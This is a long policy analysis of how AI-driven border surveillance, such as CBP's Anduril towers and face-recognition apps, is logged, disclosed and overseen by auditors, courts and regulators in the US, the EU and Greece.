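Software can narrow the list. In August 2026 Flock announced that all police customers would have to use its audit tool, which flags abnormal searches and locks the user out until someone reviews them. Rankin and Lauer report that the voluntary version had just helped police in Savannah, Georgia, discover misuse, and that six employees lost their jobs. But a tool that flags abnormal behaviour will tend not to catch misuse that has become normal, so it might not have flagged immigration searches by hundreds of departments.

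### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will require logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this requirement starts on December 2, 2027 for the group that includes remote face recognition.

The law's text, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance, they must at least show:

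- when each use began and ended
- which database the system searched
- the input, such as a photo, that led to a match
- who verified the result.

The requirement to identify the people who verified a result is valuable because it stops an agency from claiming human review without being able to name a reviewer. But the minimum doesn't include the score, the threshold, the software version or what the police did next. The general duty to record events relevant to risk may cover some of these, depending on how regulators interpret it.

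The minimum also covers only inputs that led to a match. If the software fails to recognise someone who is in the database, the log need not include the photo, so missed matches could be as invisible as missed detections at a border tower. The limit is defensible because logging every input would mean keeping the faces of people who matched nobody. Keeping a small random sample of the unmatched photos would be better than keeping all or none of them.

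The AI Act requires suppliers and the organisations that use their systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the rule for suppliers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers the organisations that use the systems. Regulators can obtain a supplier's logs by making a reasoned request, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*.

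Article 26 adds stricter rules for police who run face recognition on recorded images to find a particular suspect. They generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. They must document every use in the police file and let regulators see it on request, but they can withhold "sensitive operational data". If police interpret that phrase broadly, regulators might not see the most important entries.

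### When keeping records becomes surveillance

Six months of logs would help an investigator, but usefulness to investigators can justify keeping almost anything. A tower's archive also records where people went. If someone walks past a camera twice a day, a month of images might show when she leaves for work. A year of them would probably also show when she goes on holiday, whom she visits and when she stopped going to church.

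Short and unlimited retention can coexist, as in San Clemente, a city of 62,000 people on the Californian coast. CBP wants to put an Anduril tower there to watch for boats carrying migrants, on a cliff 1.5 miles inland that overlooks most of the city. Judging by CBP's photos, the tower is a model that can see up to nine miles. CBP has offered to set it to avoid scanning residential areas, but won't rule out following a smuggling case through them.

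CBP's privacy document for the towers mentions a possible 30-day limit for imagery. According to EFF, it also states that the towers will keep data to train the software and that "these records should not be deleted". In 2020 CBP said it would work with the National Archives on a schedule for deleting training data. When EFF asked for records of those discussions, the Archives had none, and CBP has not provided any.

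EFF calls the two statements a contradiction. They could be consistent if CBP deletes most images after 30 days and keeps a small selection for training. Keeping some is reasonable, because auditors may need to check what the software was trained on. But an exception with no limit on size or duration could make the 30-day rule meaningless. Residents can't tell from the document whether CBP will permanently keep a few hundred pictures of boats or thousands of pictures of the residents themselves.

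The retention priorities are also backwards, since footage that might explain a death usually disappears after a month, while images that help improve the software can be kept forever. An agency that can store training images indefinitely can hardly claim to have no room for a sample that outsiders could use to measure its errors. EFF objects that taxpayers would be paying to supply "fuel for Anduril's product". In 2019 Anduril told Privacy International that it used or accessed the data only as needed to give DHS technical support. That could include training if "technical support" is read broadly, but a sentence in a contract could settle the question.

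Logs without pictures are much less intrusive, but they can still identify people. Entries that show a person leaving the last house on a track at 6:40 every morning identify the resident as surely as a photo would. For long-term storage, the agency could round locations to the nearest kilometre and still count alerts, dismissals and false alarms.

### Warrants, automatic holds and sealed storage

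Keeping data for less time protects residents but also destroys evidence. Flock has cut the standard retention period for its camera data from 30 days to seven. The American Civil Liberties Union, a rights group often critical of the company, said this could be "a step in the right direction". Data can be kept longer if it is evidence tied to a case number. This exception helps the police more than it helps a driver who wants to prove that a stop was groundless, since the driver has no case number and may need more than a week to find a lawyer.

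Requiring a warrant restricts who can look at the data but leaves it in place. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice told Rankin and Lauer that judges should decide on searches of the Flock network, because officers now decide "who and when to search". This is a good rule for searches about a named person or car, but it suits audits less well because an auditor who wants to measure missed detections has no suspect, and so no grounds for an ordinary warrant. A warrant rule also doesn't stop the agency from deleting the footage before anyone asks for it.

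An automatic hold would prevent deletion by preserving the footage and logs from nearby towers when someone finds human remains near a tower. This would affect little footage. The records behind the journalists' count of deaths average roughly 30 cases a month. If each case preserved two weeks of footage from three towers, the total would be about 5 percent of what CBP's 803 towers record in a month. The true figure would be lower, because most of the remains lay outside the range of any tower in the study.

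The hold should not depend on the agency under investigation. Medical examiners, sheriffs and families who report someone missing could trigger it. A call from Graciela Gómez Hernández's family after her last voice message could have started a hold the same day, about two weeks before anyone recovered her remains.

But some bodies near the towers lay unnoticed for weeks or months, according to *Media Monitor*. If nobody has reported the person missing, a hold on the footage comes too late. Only longer storage can help in these cases, and sealing the footage makes longer storage less dangerous. After 30 days the system would encrypt the footage, and an outside organization would hold the key. Agents couldn't browse the footage, but an investigator could ask the organization to open the hours around a death. When the storage period ended, the organization would destroy the key, which would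 make every copy unreadable.

Residents would still have to trust the keyholder, and a future government could change the rules while the footage exists. That risk grows with the amount stored, so the agency should seal no more than it needs. A random 1 percent of footage, kept for a year, amounts to less than four days per tower and is enough to estimate how often the tower misses people. The sample would almost never include the moment a particular man walked past, so explaining individual deaths requires the full footage.

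The agency could therefore set the retention period by location. In an empty desert, cameras record few residents and a body may lie undiscovered for months, so the agency has reason to keep the full footage sealed for a year. In San Clemente, cameras would record thousands of people every day, and a passer-by would probably notice anyone who collapsed in the street. The agency could delete nearly all the footage there within days, keeping only the small sample, the footage under a hold and a log without pictures.

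## What public disclosure reveals and what agencies keep secret

A city deciding whether to accept a surveillance tower gets little help from a complete log that only the agency can read. The city needs public disclosure, the release of information about a system to people outside the agency that runs it. But an agency can disclose some facts and withhold others. It might announce a new tower in a press release and never mention how often the tower misses people.

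### What each kind of disclosure is good for

| What the public learns | Who can use it | What a smuggler or enemy gains |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists | Voters, legislators and reporters, who can't ask about something they have never heard of | Very little, unless the technology itself is a surprise |
| Where it is | Residents, city councils and researchers | A route around it, although a tower is easy to see |
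| What it may do | People it might track, and their lawyers | Some idea of which behaviour triggers an alert |
| How well it performs | Anyone deciding whether it is worth the money or the intrusion | A lot from one tower's blind spots, much less from an average |
| What harm it has done | Victims, their families and courts | Little about where to cross tonight |

Agencies are usually most open about a system's existence and most secretive about its performance and the harm it does. The need to protect operations can't fully explain this, because a count of past deaths or wrongful stops would help a smuggler far less than a map of where the system operates.

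People can also misjudge a system's abilities until they see it working. In *What AI surveillance sees in the Borderlands*, Rosenthal (2026) describes an open house at the Border Patrol station in Marfa, Texas, 60 miles from the Rio Grande. She watched an agent demonstrate a new camera by zooming in on the nearby neighbourhood, including her own house. She could read a petrol station's sign half a mile away. The agents told her that they mainly used the camera in remote areas, but she had no way to check this.

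The artist Dylan Anthony Gonzales used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request federal records, to ask CBP for every image of himself from one tower. His request gave the tower's exact coordinates, the date and a three-hour period. Someone who doesn't know that a tower is watching can't make such a request.

### Privacy impact assessments

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires US agencies to assess how a new system will collect, use and share identifiable information before they deploy it. DHS publishes many of these privacy impact assessments, but Just Security found that they don't systematically disclose or explain the use of AI. It also wants DHS to publish the shorter screening documents behind them, called privacy threshold analyses. The one for Anduril's towers, for example, revealed that CBP planned to keep training data indefinitely.

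Agencies sometimes finish privacy assessments too late. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) draws on records that advocacy groups obtained through FOIA lawsuits. It reports that US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides asylum applications, expanded a screening tool nationwide before anyone had approved its privacy assessment. The tool flags applications for extra scrutiny. Applicants don't learn that it has flagged them, and officers need special permission to raise its findings in an interview.

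Mackler proposes suspending any system that lacks a completed, public privacy assessment, which would need no new law. This is a good idea because officials who want the system would then have a reason to finish the assessment. But these assessments cover what happens to personal information. Even an excellent one might not reveal that a surveillance tower often misses people, because someone the tower never detects leaves no personal data to protect.

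### The Homeland Security inventory

DHS also publishes an inventory of its AI systems. According to the department's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), each entry in the 2024 edition showed whether the system was in use, whether it might affect rights or safety, and whether it involved face recognition. The inventory grew from 67 entries in 2023 to 158 active ones in 2024, and FedScoop counted 205 active ones in January 2026.

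CBP's 2024 entries included autonomous surveillance towers, according to Brookings' *How tech powers immigration enforcement*. DHS had decided that CBP's software for telling people from animals did not affect rights, so it didn't have to publish the software's risks. A different decision might not have helped much, because CBP used the same paragraph for every system that did count as affecting rights or safety, unless the system had an extension. In that paragraph, CBP stated that it had dealt with the risks and that the details "may be law enforcement sensitive", as Just Security reported.

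The January 2026 inventory was more informative about face recognition. It listed the Mobile Fortify app, which 404 Media had already revealed, for both CBP and ICE, with a start date of May 2025. It also disclosed that ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment, harm monitoring or fail-safe. DHS deserves some credit for publishing such an embarrassing entry.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact systems or stop using them. DHS updated the inventory only in July. It had filled in most of the missing safeguards, but FedScoop found some strange changes:

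- CBP downgraded a tool that lets travellers confirm their identity by phone, gave no reason and deleted what it had written about the tool's risks.
- ICE moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a system from the minimum safeguards, and deleted its safeguard entries. The tool had been operational since September 2025.
- The Coast Guard retired a tool for spotting people in distress in the water. The previous edition had called it a pilot, although it had been in operation since September 2024.

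Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained that when DHS decides a system is lower risk, "the file gets thinner". DHS could easily fix this by keeping the old entry online, with the date of each change and the reason for it.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the two cybersecurity entries in DHS's AI inventory and found that one wasn't AI. At the time, DHS did not verify whether entries were AI. It has since introduced a fuller review, and GAO has closed its recommendation. Two entries are too few to estimate an error rate, and the audit didn't cover towers or face recognition. Checking listed entries also can't reveal which systems are missing from the inventory.

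According to Mackler, the FOIA records show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed only 23. Delay may explain some of the gap, since DHS published a much larger edition that December. CBP's internal records showed 62 active systems, close to the roughly 60 it now lists publicly. The comparison suggests that the inventory has improved, but outsiders needed a lawsuit to get the internal records.

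Agencies don't have to disclose some systems. DHS's intelligence office follows separate rules that require no public disclosure, and GAO notes that the Defense Department is exempt from certain inventory requirements. The public can therefore learn more about an immigration agency's translation app than about military software that helps choose targets.

### The EU's closed register

The EU's AI Act sets up a public database of high-risk AI systems, but Article 49 puts the entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section. Only the European Commission and designated national authorities can read it. Software that detects people at a border belongs in this section. The Act does not cover purely military systems.

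The entries in the secure section are also shorter. They leave out the description of the data a system uses and how it works, and they don't have to include the summary of its effects on fundamental rights that other public bodies must provide. A regulator can learn from the register whom to question, but will still have to ask for much of the important information.

A closed register is better than none, because it gives regulators a list of systems to inspect. But hiding every entry goes much further than security requires. The EU could publish the number of border systems in each country and each system's general purpose. This would give members of parliament enough information to ask about the systems without revealing to smugglers where any camera points.

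### How outsiders mapped the towers

The first version of EFF's tower map, in March 2023, showed more than 290 towers, and by January 2026 the map showed 585. The researchers started with purchasing records and with environmental assessments, many of which gave coordinates. They then looked for the towers in satellite and street-level images. They used a virtual reality headset to view the border as if standing there, and the view was often better from the Mexican side. They also drove along the border, and EFF reports that they found one Anduril tower in New Mexico that appeared in no public record.

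Samuel Chambers told Reason that before EFF's map, researchers had to rely on scattered documents, word of mouth or their own searches (*The Government Is Turning Border Surveillance on Everyday Americans*). He planned to use EFF's data to study whether towers push people onto harder routes. The journalists who counted deaths near towers also depended on the data. EFF lets anyone reuse it, which makes such work easier to start and easier for others to check.

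The Intercept (2023) pointed out that the map also weakened CBP's usual answer to privacy complaints, that the towers stand in remote places. Many are in towns. In Mission, Texas, EFF found an Anduril tower beside a caravan park, where it couldn't monitor the border without also recording the community. Local governments may know no more than residents do. In 2022, CBP launched a surveillance balloon over Nogales, Arizona, without telling the city first.

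Privacy advocates in California copied the method to map dozens of licence-plate readers that appeared to belong to the Border Patrol, and asked the state to withdraw the readers' permits, according to *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (Fry and Johnson, 2026).

Smugglers can also use the map, and one website is easier to consult than many environmental reports. But the government had already published many of the coordinates, and the towers are visible from the ground. The map also doesn't show whether a camera works or which alerts it sent.

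### The dispute in San Clemente

CBP wants to put a tower on land owned by San Clemente to look for pangas, small open boats that smugglers use. Because CBP needed a lease from the city, residents had an unusual chance to question a surveillance system before it was installed.

The San Clemente council discussed the plan on November 18, 2025. Council member Zhen Wu asked staff to return with explicit privacy protections in the lease, according to Voice of OC's *San Clemente Eyes Installing Border Patrol Cameras to Look for Panga Boats* (2025). The city proposed a clause banning surveillance of residential areas. CBP rejected it and offered only the cameras' setting for avoiding homes, so that agents could still follow smugglers inland. A ban would be "contrary to the spirit and intent of the deployment", according to the staff report quoted by EFF.

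CBP's reason supports adding an exception to the clause, but not leaving the clause out. The lease could have allowed agents to follow people into a neighbourhood only when the system had first detected them at sea, and required CBP to report each year how often this happened. That is close to what CBP said it intended to do. By refusing any contractual limit, CBP asked the city to rely on a setting that CBP could change later.

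City staff also told residents that nobody from the city could watch the system in use. Voice of OC (2026) reported that CBP called the screen proprietary and said viewing it required a special clearance. CBP might occasionally share screenshots to show that agents weren't watching neighbourhoods. Screenshots that CBP chose would prove almost nothing, but the city could learn more from moments it chose at random. If the camera pointed at homes 1 percent of the time, 50 random moments would give the city about a 39 percent chance of catching this at least once, and 300 would give it about a 95 percent chance.

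On January 20, 2026, the council approved the lease by three votes to one, with Wu abstaining. Mayor Rick Loeffler, a former police officer, saw it as a matter of public safety. Another supporter, Victor Cabral, argued that phone companies collect more data on residents than the camera would. More than 20 people spoke, and only a couple were in favour. Farzan reports in *San Clemente approves controversial Border Patrol agreement to deploy coastal surveillance cameras* that city officials acknowledged landings in San Clemente had not increased. The lease runs for five years, with options for another 15, for a single payment of $10.

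Mark Enmeier, the plan's main opponent on the council, voted against it and warned that the cameras could lead to "AI analytics". But CBP's own privacy document describes towers that already use AI to classify and track people. If even Enmeier saw this as a future danger, the public debate had not made clear what the city was about to accept.

The council has approved the lease, but the tower may not have been built yet. L.A. TACO's *Border Patrol Intercepts Vessel Holding 23 Migrants West of San Clemente Island* (2026) reports that the council's resolution authorised the city manager to sign the lease. In April, three months later, EFF still described CBP as seeking permission and urged the city to refuse. *San Clemente approves cameras being set on their coastline* (2026), in the student newspaper The Growling Wolverine, reports that the cameras were not in place and officials were still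 deciding whether to install them. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2026) lists no later development.

The border city of Calexico, California, had a similar argument in 2024 over a surveillance tower in a public park. The lease was on the consent agenda, a list of items a council normally passes together without debate. In *Surveillance Tower Lease between Calexico and U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2024), EFF asked the council to discuss the lease separately and delay the vote. One council member replied that people should take their privacy concerns to CBP or the Border Patrol, according to inewsource (2024). The council renewed the lease. But as landlord, the city could have demanded answers as a condition of signing, which a resident writing to CBP can't do.

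### When secrecy is justified

Agencies fear evasion most, because smugglers would exploit any blind spot they knew about. Secrecy can also deter smugglers by letting them overestimate the towers. If they believe that towers detect 99 percent of people and the real figure is 70 percent, publishing it may encourage more of them to try. This matters if RAND is right that deterrence is the towers' main benefit. But secrecy also misleads the legislators who fund the towers and any family that expects a tower to notice a lost relative.

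Staff safety is a good reason to withhold some records. A live log showing that the nearest free patrol is 25 minutes away would help smugglers and could endanger an agent working alone. The same entry is much less sensitive a year later, especially if a code replaces the agent's name.

Intelligence sources need longer protection, and an agency can have a sound reason to withhold a fact that looks harmless to outsiders. Suppose a navy flags ten ships because it can intercept the model of satellite phone they carry. If it publishes the list, an enemy may notice that the ships all carry that model and change phones. The navy would then lose the source even though it never mentioned the phones.

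Agencies apply these arguments too widely. CBP used its standard paragraph about sensitive information even for CBP One, an app for asylum seekers. The app's failures, including trouble recognising darker-skinned faces, were already public, and Just Security notes that DHS had published extensive details of its AI several months earlier. Secrecy also doesn't always protect the people in the records. In 2019 a breach at CBP's plate-reader supplier leaked 105,000 licence-plate images, according to EFF.

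### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has worked as a White House national security lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes national security work even harder to oversee. The work is already a black box to the public because so much of it is classified, so democracies rely on substitutes, such as legislators on intelligence committees, inspectors general and government lawyers, who can see secrets and ask questions on the public's behalf. AI adds a second black box because even the people using a system may not know why it produced a particular result.

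The two kinds of secrecy make each other worse. Outside experts who might understand the software have no access to it, so the checking is left to officials who may not understand it. A legislator who asks why an army thought a boat was hostile might be told, truthfully, that the system gave it a score of 93 percent, which doesn't explain the judgment. This greatly weakens the usual defence of secrecy, that somebody with a clearance is checking.

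An inspector can measure a system's mistakes without understanding every calculation inside it. For example, the inspector could run 1,000 recordings of known boats through the software and count how many civilian boats it labelled hostile. This wouldn't fully explain how the software works or end the secrecy around it, and the software might still fail on a kind of boat that wasn't in the test. But the results would give a legislator a much better basis for questions than a general assurance that the system works. The inspector needs technical skill and permission to run tests, as well as a security clearance.

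### Delays, averages and inspectors

An agency can disclose some information without publishing everything by delaying release, publishing only averages or totals, or limiting access to people with a clearance. Suppose it has 100 surveillance towers, of which 80 detect 95 percent of the people who pass and 20 detect only 45 percent. The average is 85 percent. A smuggler who knows only the average and picks a tower at random has a 15 percent chance of getting past. With a list of the weak towers, the chance rises to 55 percent. Publishing only the average therefore gives voters a useful figure without revealing which towers are weak.

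The average also hides the 20 bad towers from people who live or get lost near them. The agency could publish the spread as well, for example that one tower in five detects fewer than half the people it should, and name the bad towers after it has repaired them. A fixed date for naming them would be better, because otherwise an agency could keep the list secret forever by never repairing the towers.

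Delayed disclosure works well for facts that go out of date, such as patrol positions and the details of a finished operation. But someone who needs to challenge a false match before being deported has to know about it right away, even if the public doesn't.

Inspectors with security clearance can see details that averaged or delayed public figures conceal, such as data on individual towers, recent alerts and intelligence sources. But their conclusions are of limited use to voters unless the inspectors can publish some of them. An inspector might report that a programme met its detection target at 68 of 100 towers, without naming the towers. The agency should be able to ask for a specific secret to be removed, but it should not be able to rewrite the conclusions.

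### Does disclosure make people trust surveillance more?

Experiments in other parts of government suggest that openness may not win people over, though officials often hope it will. For *Transparency of Public Decision-Making* (2010), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave people different amounts of information about a local council's decisions. Those who received more information thought the council less competent than those who received none did. People who saw only a restricted version of the minutes thought it less honest. An agency that answers questions about risk with a standard paragraph may also seem less honest.

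Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2013) compared the Netherlands and South Korea in *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*. Transparency had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust in both countries, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. Transparency is therefore unlikely to affect trust the same way everywhere.

Public trust also depends on what officials disclose. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen tested people's reactions to software that refused a visa or flagged suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, although the effects varied between the two cases. An explanation is more useful to most people than computer code because they can understand the reason given and may be able to show that it is wrong.

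René Kizilcec found a limit to the benefits of transparency in *How Much Information?* (2016), an experiment with students whose classmates had graded their work. When a grade was lower than a student expected, a short explanation of how the software had adjusted it helped preserve trust, but more detail about the calculation reduced trust again.

None of these experiments involved a surveillance tower, and someone reading about a council has much less at stake than someone whose house is on camera. A local explanation may also reassure a San Clemente resident but not a migrant who fears arrest. The results are still a good reason for agencies not to promise that disclosure will make them popular.

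Lower trust is the right response when residents believe that a tower detects 95 percent of people in danger and then learn that it detects 60 percent. Otherwise a family might delay calling for help because it assumes that agents already know where a missing relative is. Trust can also rise for bad reasons, as it did when the West Point cadets were given only a description of extensive testing.

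A more useful experiment would show some people the record of an accurate tower and others the record of an inaccurate one. Good disclosure should raise trust in the accurate tower and lower it in the inaccurate one. A leaflet that raised trust in both would be effective advertising for the agency, but it would not help residents judge whether to let the agency build a tower above their homes.

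## Courts, regulators, auditors and suppliers as outside checks

A leaflet with a tower's true detection rate may persuade a city to refuse a lease, but it won't repair a tower that is already standing. Someone outside the agency has to order the repair, or make it costly to go without one. Four questions help to judge whether a court, regulator, auditor or supplier can do that:

- Can it see the system and its records?
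- Can it compel the agency to change?
- Is it independent of the agency?
- Can a person whom the system has harmed set it in motion?

One unmet condition can make an outside check useless. Even an independent, powerful court can't help a driver who never learns that an algorithm prompted the police to stop him.

### An auditor that can see but not compel

GAO does well on access and independence. Its staff questioned CBP, ICE and the Secret Service for *Law Enforcement* (2024), the audit behind EFF's criticism of the border towers. They asked about the monitoring technology the agencies could use in public places without a warrant. The three agencies, which employ about 98 percent of DHS's law enforcement officers, reported more than 20 types, from licence-plate readers to drones.

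The auditors compared the written policy for each technology with six privacy protections, which cover what staff may collect, what they may use it for, whom they may share it with, how they secure it, how long they keep it and who oversees them. The standard was low, since a policy passed on a protection if it discussed it at all. As EFF pointed out, CBP's policies for towers, tethered balloons and ground sensors still failed on all six. CBP's policy for openly worn body cameras and ICE's policy for plate readers passed on all six, so an adequate policy can't be very hard to write.

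CBP replied that its privacy impact assessments deal with these protections. GAO answered that agencies write those assessments for the public and may leave out sensitive details that their own staff need. One ICE assessment covers six technologies, including pole cameras, small drones and devices that locate mobile phones.

The audit did not check two of DHS's standard privacy principles, data quality and individual participation, which concern whether information is accurate and whether a person can get it corrected. GAO considered them either not directly applicable to law enforcement or outside the audit's scope. As a result, a tower policy could have passed on all six protections without addressing false alarms.

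GAO also looked at bias. DHS's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties admitted that it didn't know all the technologies in use. Agencies could ask its advice about bias but didn't have to, and it had not done any of its full civil rights assessments for a decade. GAO recommended that the office assess every monitoring technology for bias before and during use, and DHS agreed.

In June 2025 DHS asked GAO to close both bias recommendations because DHS had issued layoff notices to the office's employees. GAO refused, pointing out that the law establishes the officer's post. In early 2026 GAO still listed all five of the audit's recommendations as open, including one on CBP's technology policies, which CBP had expected to fix by November 2025.

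An agency can thus disable an internal check without repealing any rule if it removes the staff responsible. The civil rights office also investigates complaints from the public, so the layoffs threatened a way for people to seek redress.

GAO can't force DHS to comply. It can only report to Congress, which controls the money. By July 2026, DHS had carried out five of the 39 recommendations that GAO had marked as priorities in May 2025, according to HSToday's *DHS Faces 39 Priority Recommendations Across Disaster Response, Cybersecurity, and Border Security*. Some recommendations take years to carry out, but the rate is still poor. A rancher or a migrant also can't require GAO to open an audit. Eight members of Congress requested the audit on monitoring technology.

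DHS also has an inspector general, who works within the department but whose independence the law protects. Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that the inspector general found the department did too little to check whether its AI complied with privacy and civil rights rules.

### The White House rules on high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, contains the current federal rules on high-impact AI. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. The agency must then monitor the system, train the operators, and offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". An agency that can't meet the requirements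 must stop using the AI. The law firm HWG (2025) noted that the memo kept much of the previous administration's framework but put less emphasis on discrimination and civil rights.

DHS had exempted CBP's tool for telling people from animals because an agent reviews its output. The memo weakens that excuse, since AI can be high-impact under the current rules with or without human oversight. But AI counts as high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action, and agency officials make that judgment themselves. CBP could argue that an alert is only a prompt, and that an agent's review of the image is the real basis for sending a patrol.

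That argument fails for missed detections, because no agent looks at a picture unless the software sends an alert. On a fair reading of the definition, a tower that people's lives may depend on is high-impact because it can fail to send an alert.

Agencies have other ways around the requirements:

- A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The memo sets no maximum for either.
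- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". FedScoop found that most agencies don't mention waivers in their inventories.
- The memo doesn't cover AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the high-impact requirements.

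The memo would normally cover software in a border tower, but it would not cover the same software in a military command post. For military systems like that, it refers agencies to the Defense Department's own policies.

The memo is a weak outside check. It requires an independent reviewer for each impact assessment, but that reviewer is someone "within the agency" who didn't help develop the system. The budget office can demand documents, though it answers to the same president as the agency. The memo also states that it creates no rights for the public, so a man whom agents detain after a false match can't sue on the grounds that nobody tested the app.

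An agency's practice can also depart quickly from its internal rules. A 2023 DHS policy barred officers from using face recognition as the sole basis for law enforcement action, and officials told GAO that they didn't use it to scan the general public. By 2026, immigration agents were scanning people in the street, and ICE was calling a match "definitive".

Mackler proposes independent audits, because DHS now largely decides how much scrutiny its own systems get. States could also provide some oversight, but a December 2025 executive order threatens them with lawsuits and lost funding if they adopt AI rules that the administration considers burdensome.

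### Redress in US courts

Courts can order an agency to change and can award money. In 2014 a federal court in Oregon ruled that the redress process for people on the No Fly List was unconstitutional. The government then began telling US citizens and permanent residents who had been refused boarding whether they were on the list.

Getting a case into court is difficult because the person suing needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the court could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and rights groups who objected to secret surveillance lacked standing, because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to. Someone with a secret risk score would have the same problem. A resident who can see a surveillance tower from her home has better evidence, but GAO explains that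 officers generally need a warrant only where people have a reasonable expectation of privacy, which they often lack in public places.

Compensation is even harder to get, because the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States over negligence by its employees but not over decisions that involve policy discretion. Decisions about where to build a tower, how much to spend on repairs and how to set the alert threshold would probably all count as discretion. This exception would offer much less protection if an agent ignored a mandatory rule. A binding rule that agents must open every image before dismissing an alert could therefore help bereaved families in court as well as help protect people in the desert.

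The Act also excludes claims that arise in foreign countries or from combat in wartime, so a family abroad cannot use it to sue if an army bombs their house because of a wrong label. Suing the individual officer rarely works either. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let an innkeeper near the Canadian border sue a Border Patrol agent for alleged excessive force, and left it to Congress to authorize such suits.

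Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor can escape liability for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor warned of dangers that only it knew about. Some courts have applied this defence to civilian equipment too. A tower's supplier could therefore defend itself by citing CBP's specifications while CBP cited its own discretion, and nobody would pay damages. A minimum detection rate in the purchase contract would make the supplier's defence harder, since a tower below that rate wouldn't meet the specification.

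### What the EU's AI Act covers at the border

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power over border systems, but it exempts AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on a system's purpose, not its owner. In 2021, for example, the Greek Navy bought five unmanned helicopters for maritime security and surveillance, according to *Digital Patrolling* (Fill, 2025), a study of border technology in Greece and Spain. AI software on such a helicopter would be exempt if the navy used it only to track warships. If the navy also used it to search for migrants' boats for the border police, the exemption should no longer apply. A ministry could still call the whole fleet a matter of national security, and regulators might have to go to court to gain access.

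Border systems count as high-risk if they detect or identify people, assess the risk a traveller poses or help to decide asylum claims, but not if they only verify travel documents. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training data and test for accuracy, and public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the systems. In each country, the data protection authority or a similarly independent body must supervise border systems, and anyone can complain to it. As written, these rules meet all four conditions for a good outside check.

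The Act generally requires two competent people to verify a remote biometric match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can drop this requirement for police, migration and border authorities if it considers the requirement disproportionate, which leaves a large gap where the safeguard matters most. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 30 percent of false matches. Two reviewers working independently would both accept only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), but if the second copied the first, the figure would still be 30 percent. A border agency can reasonably object that double checks take twice the staff time. That may be a good objection at a passport desk, where a mistake delays someone by a few minutes, but it is a bad one when a match leads to detention.

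The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties for border systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Supporters of the delay could say that the technical standards were unfinished, which made it hard for suppliers to comply. Until the duties begin, border agencies can keep buying systems that nobody has tested under the Act. Fill, whose research predates the Act, writes in a 2024 foreword that the Act "largely falls short" in regulating AI at borders.

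### The Greek fine and the gap around drones

Data protection law already applies, and in Greece it has had some effect. The Greek government watches migrant camps with Centaur, a system of cameras and motion-analysis software that sends its data to a control centre in Athens. A companion system, Hyperion, controls who enters and leaves. In 2022 several rights groups and an academic asked the Hellenic Data Protection Authority to investigate. In April 2024 the authority fined the Ministry of Migration and Asylum €175,000 after finding that it had not properly assessed the systems' risks or cooperated fully with the investigation. The authority gave the ministry three months to comply with the law.

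The authority was independent, obtained enough evidence to rule and could order changes. The complaint came from outside the government, and no camp resident had to hire a lawyer or prove a personal injury. But the case took two years, during which the cameras could keep running. The order to comply was probably more valuable than the fine, because the fine moved money from one part of the state to another.

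The same authority had more difficulty with police drones. Greek police could originally use drones only to monitor traffic and look for forest fires. A 2019 presidential decree also let them use drones against illegal immigration at the border. Greek law already required a decree to specify what personal data a surveillance system may process, how police must keep its use proportionate and how they must protect the data. But the 2019 decree only required police to process images according to existing legislation, so neither the law nor the decree specified these safeguards.

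The authority told the police that they needed a proper legal basis and an impact assessment. In 2020 another decree set general rules for surveillance in public places, including by unmanned vehicles, but allowed it for purposes ranging from national defence to preventing crimes against public order. In research completed in 2022, Fill found a lack of court decisions directly on border drones. This lack matters because a court can strike down a bad law, while a data protection authority usually has to work within it. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an entire directive on keeping communications data because it interfered disproportionately with privacy.

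### Armed forces mostly check themselves

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, member states must review each new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and needn't publish the result. The United States, which has not joined the protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy.

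Surveillance software is hard to fit into these reviews because a program that lists suspected militants isn't obviously a weapon. Reviewers would do better to look at how an army uses it. If commanders rely on the list to choose whom to attack, its error rate can matter as much as a missile's accuracy. A review may also become outdated when the supplier retrains the software, so a large update should lead to a new review.

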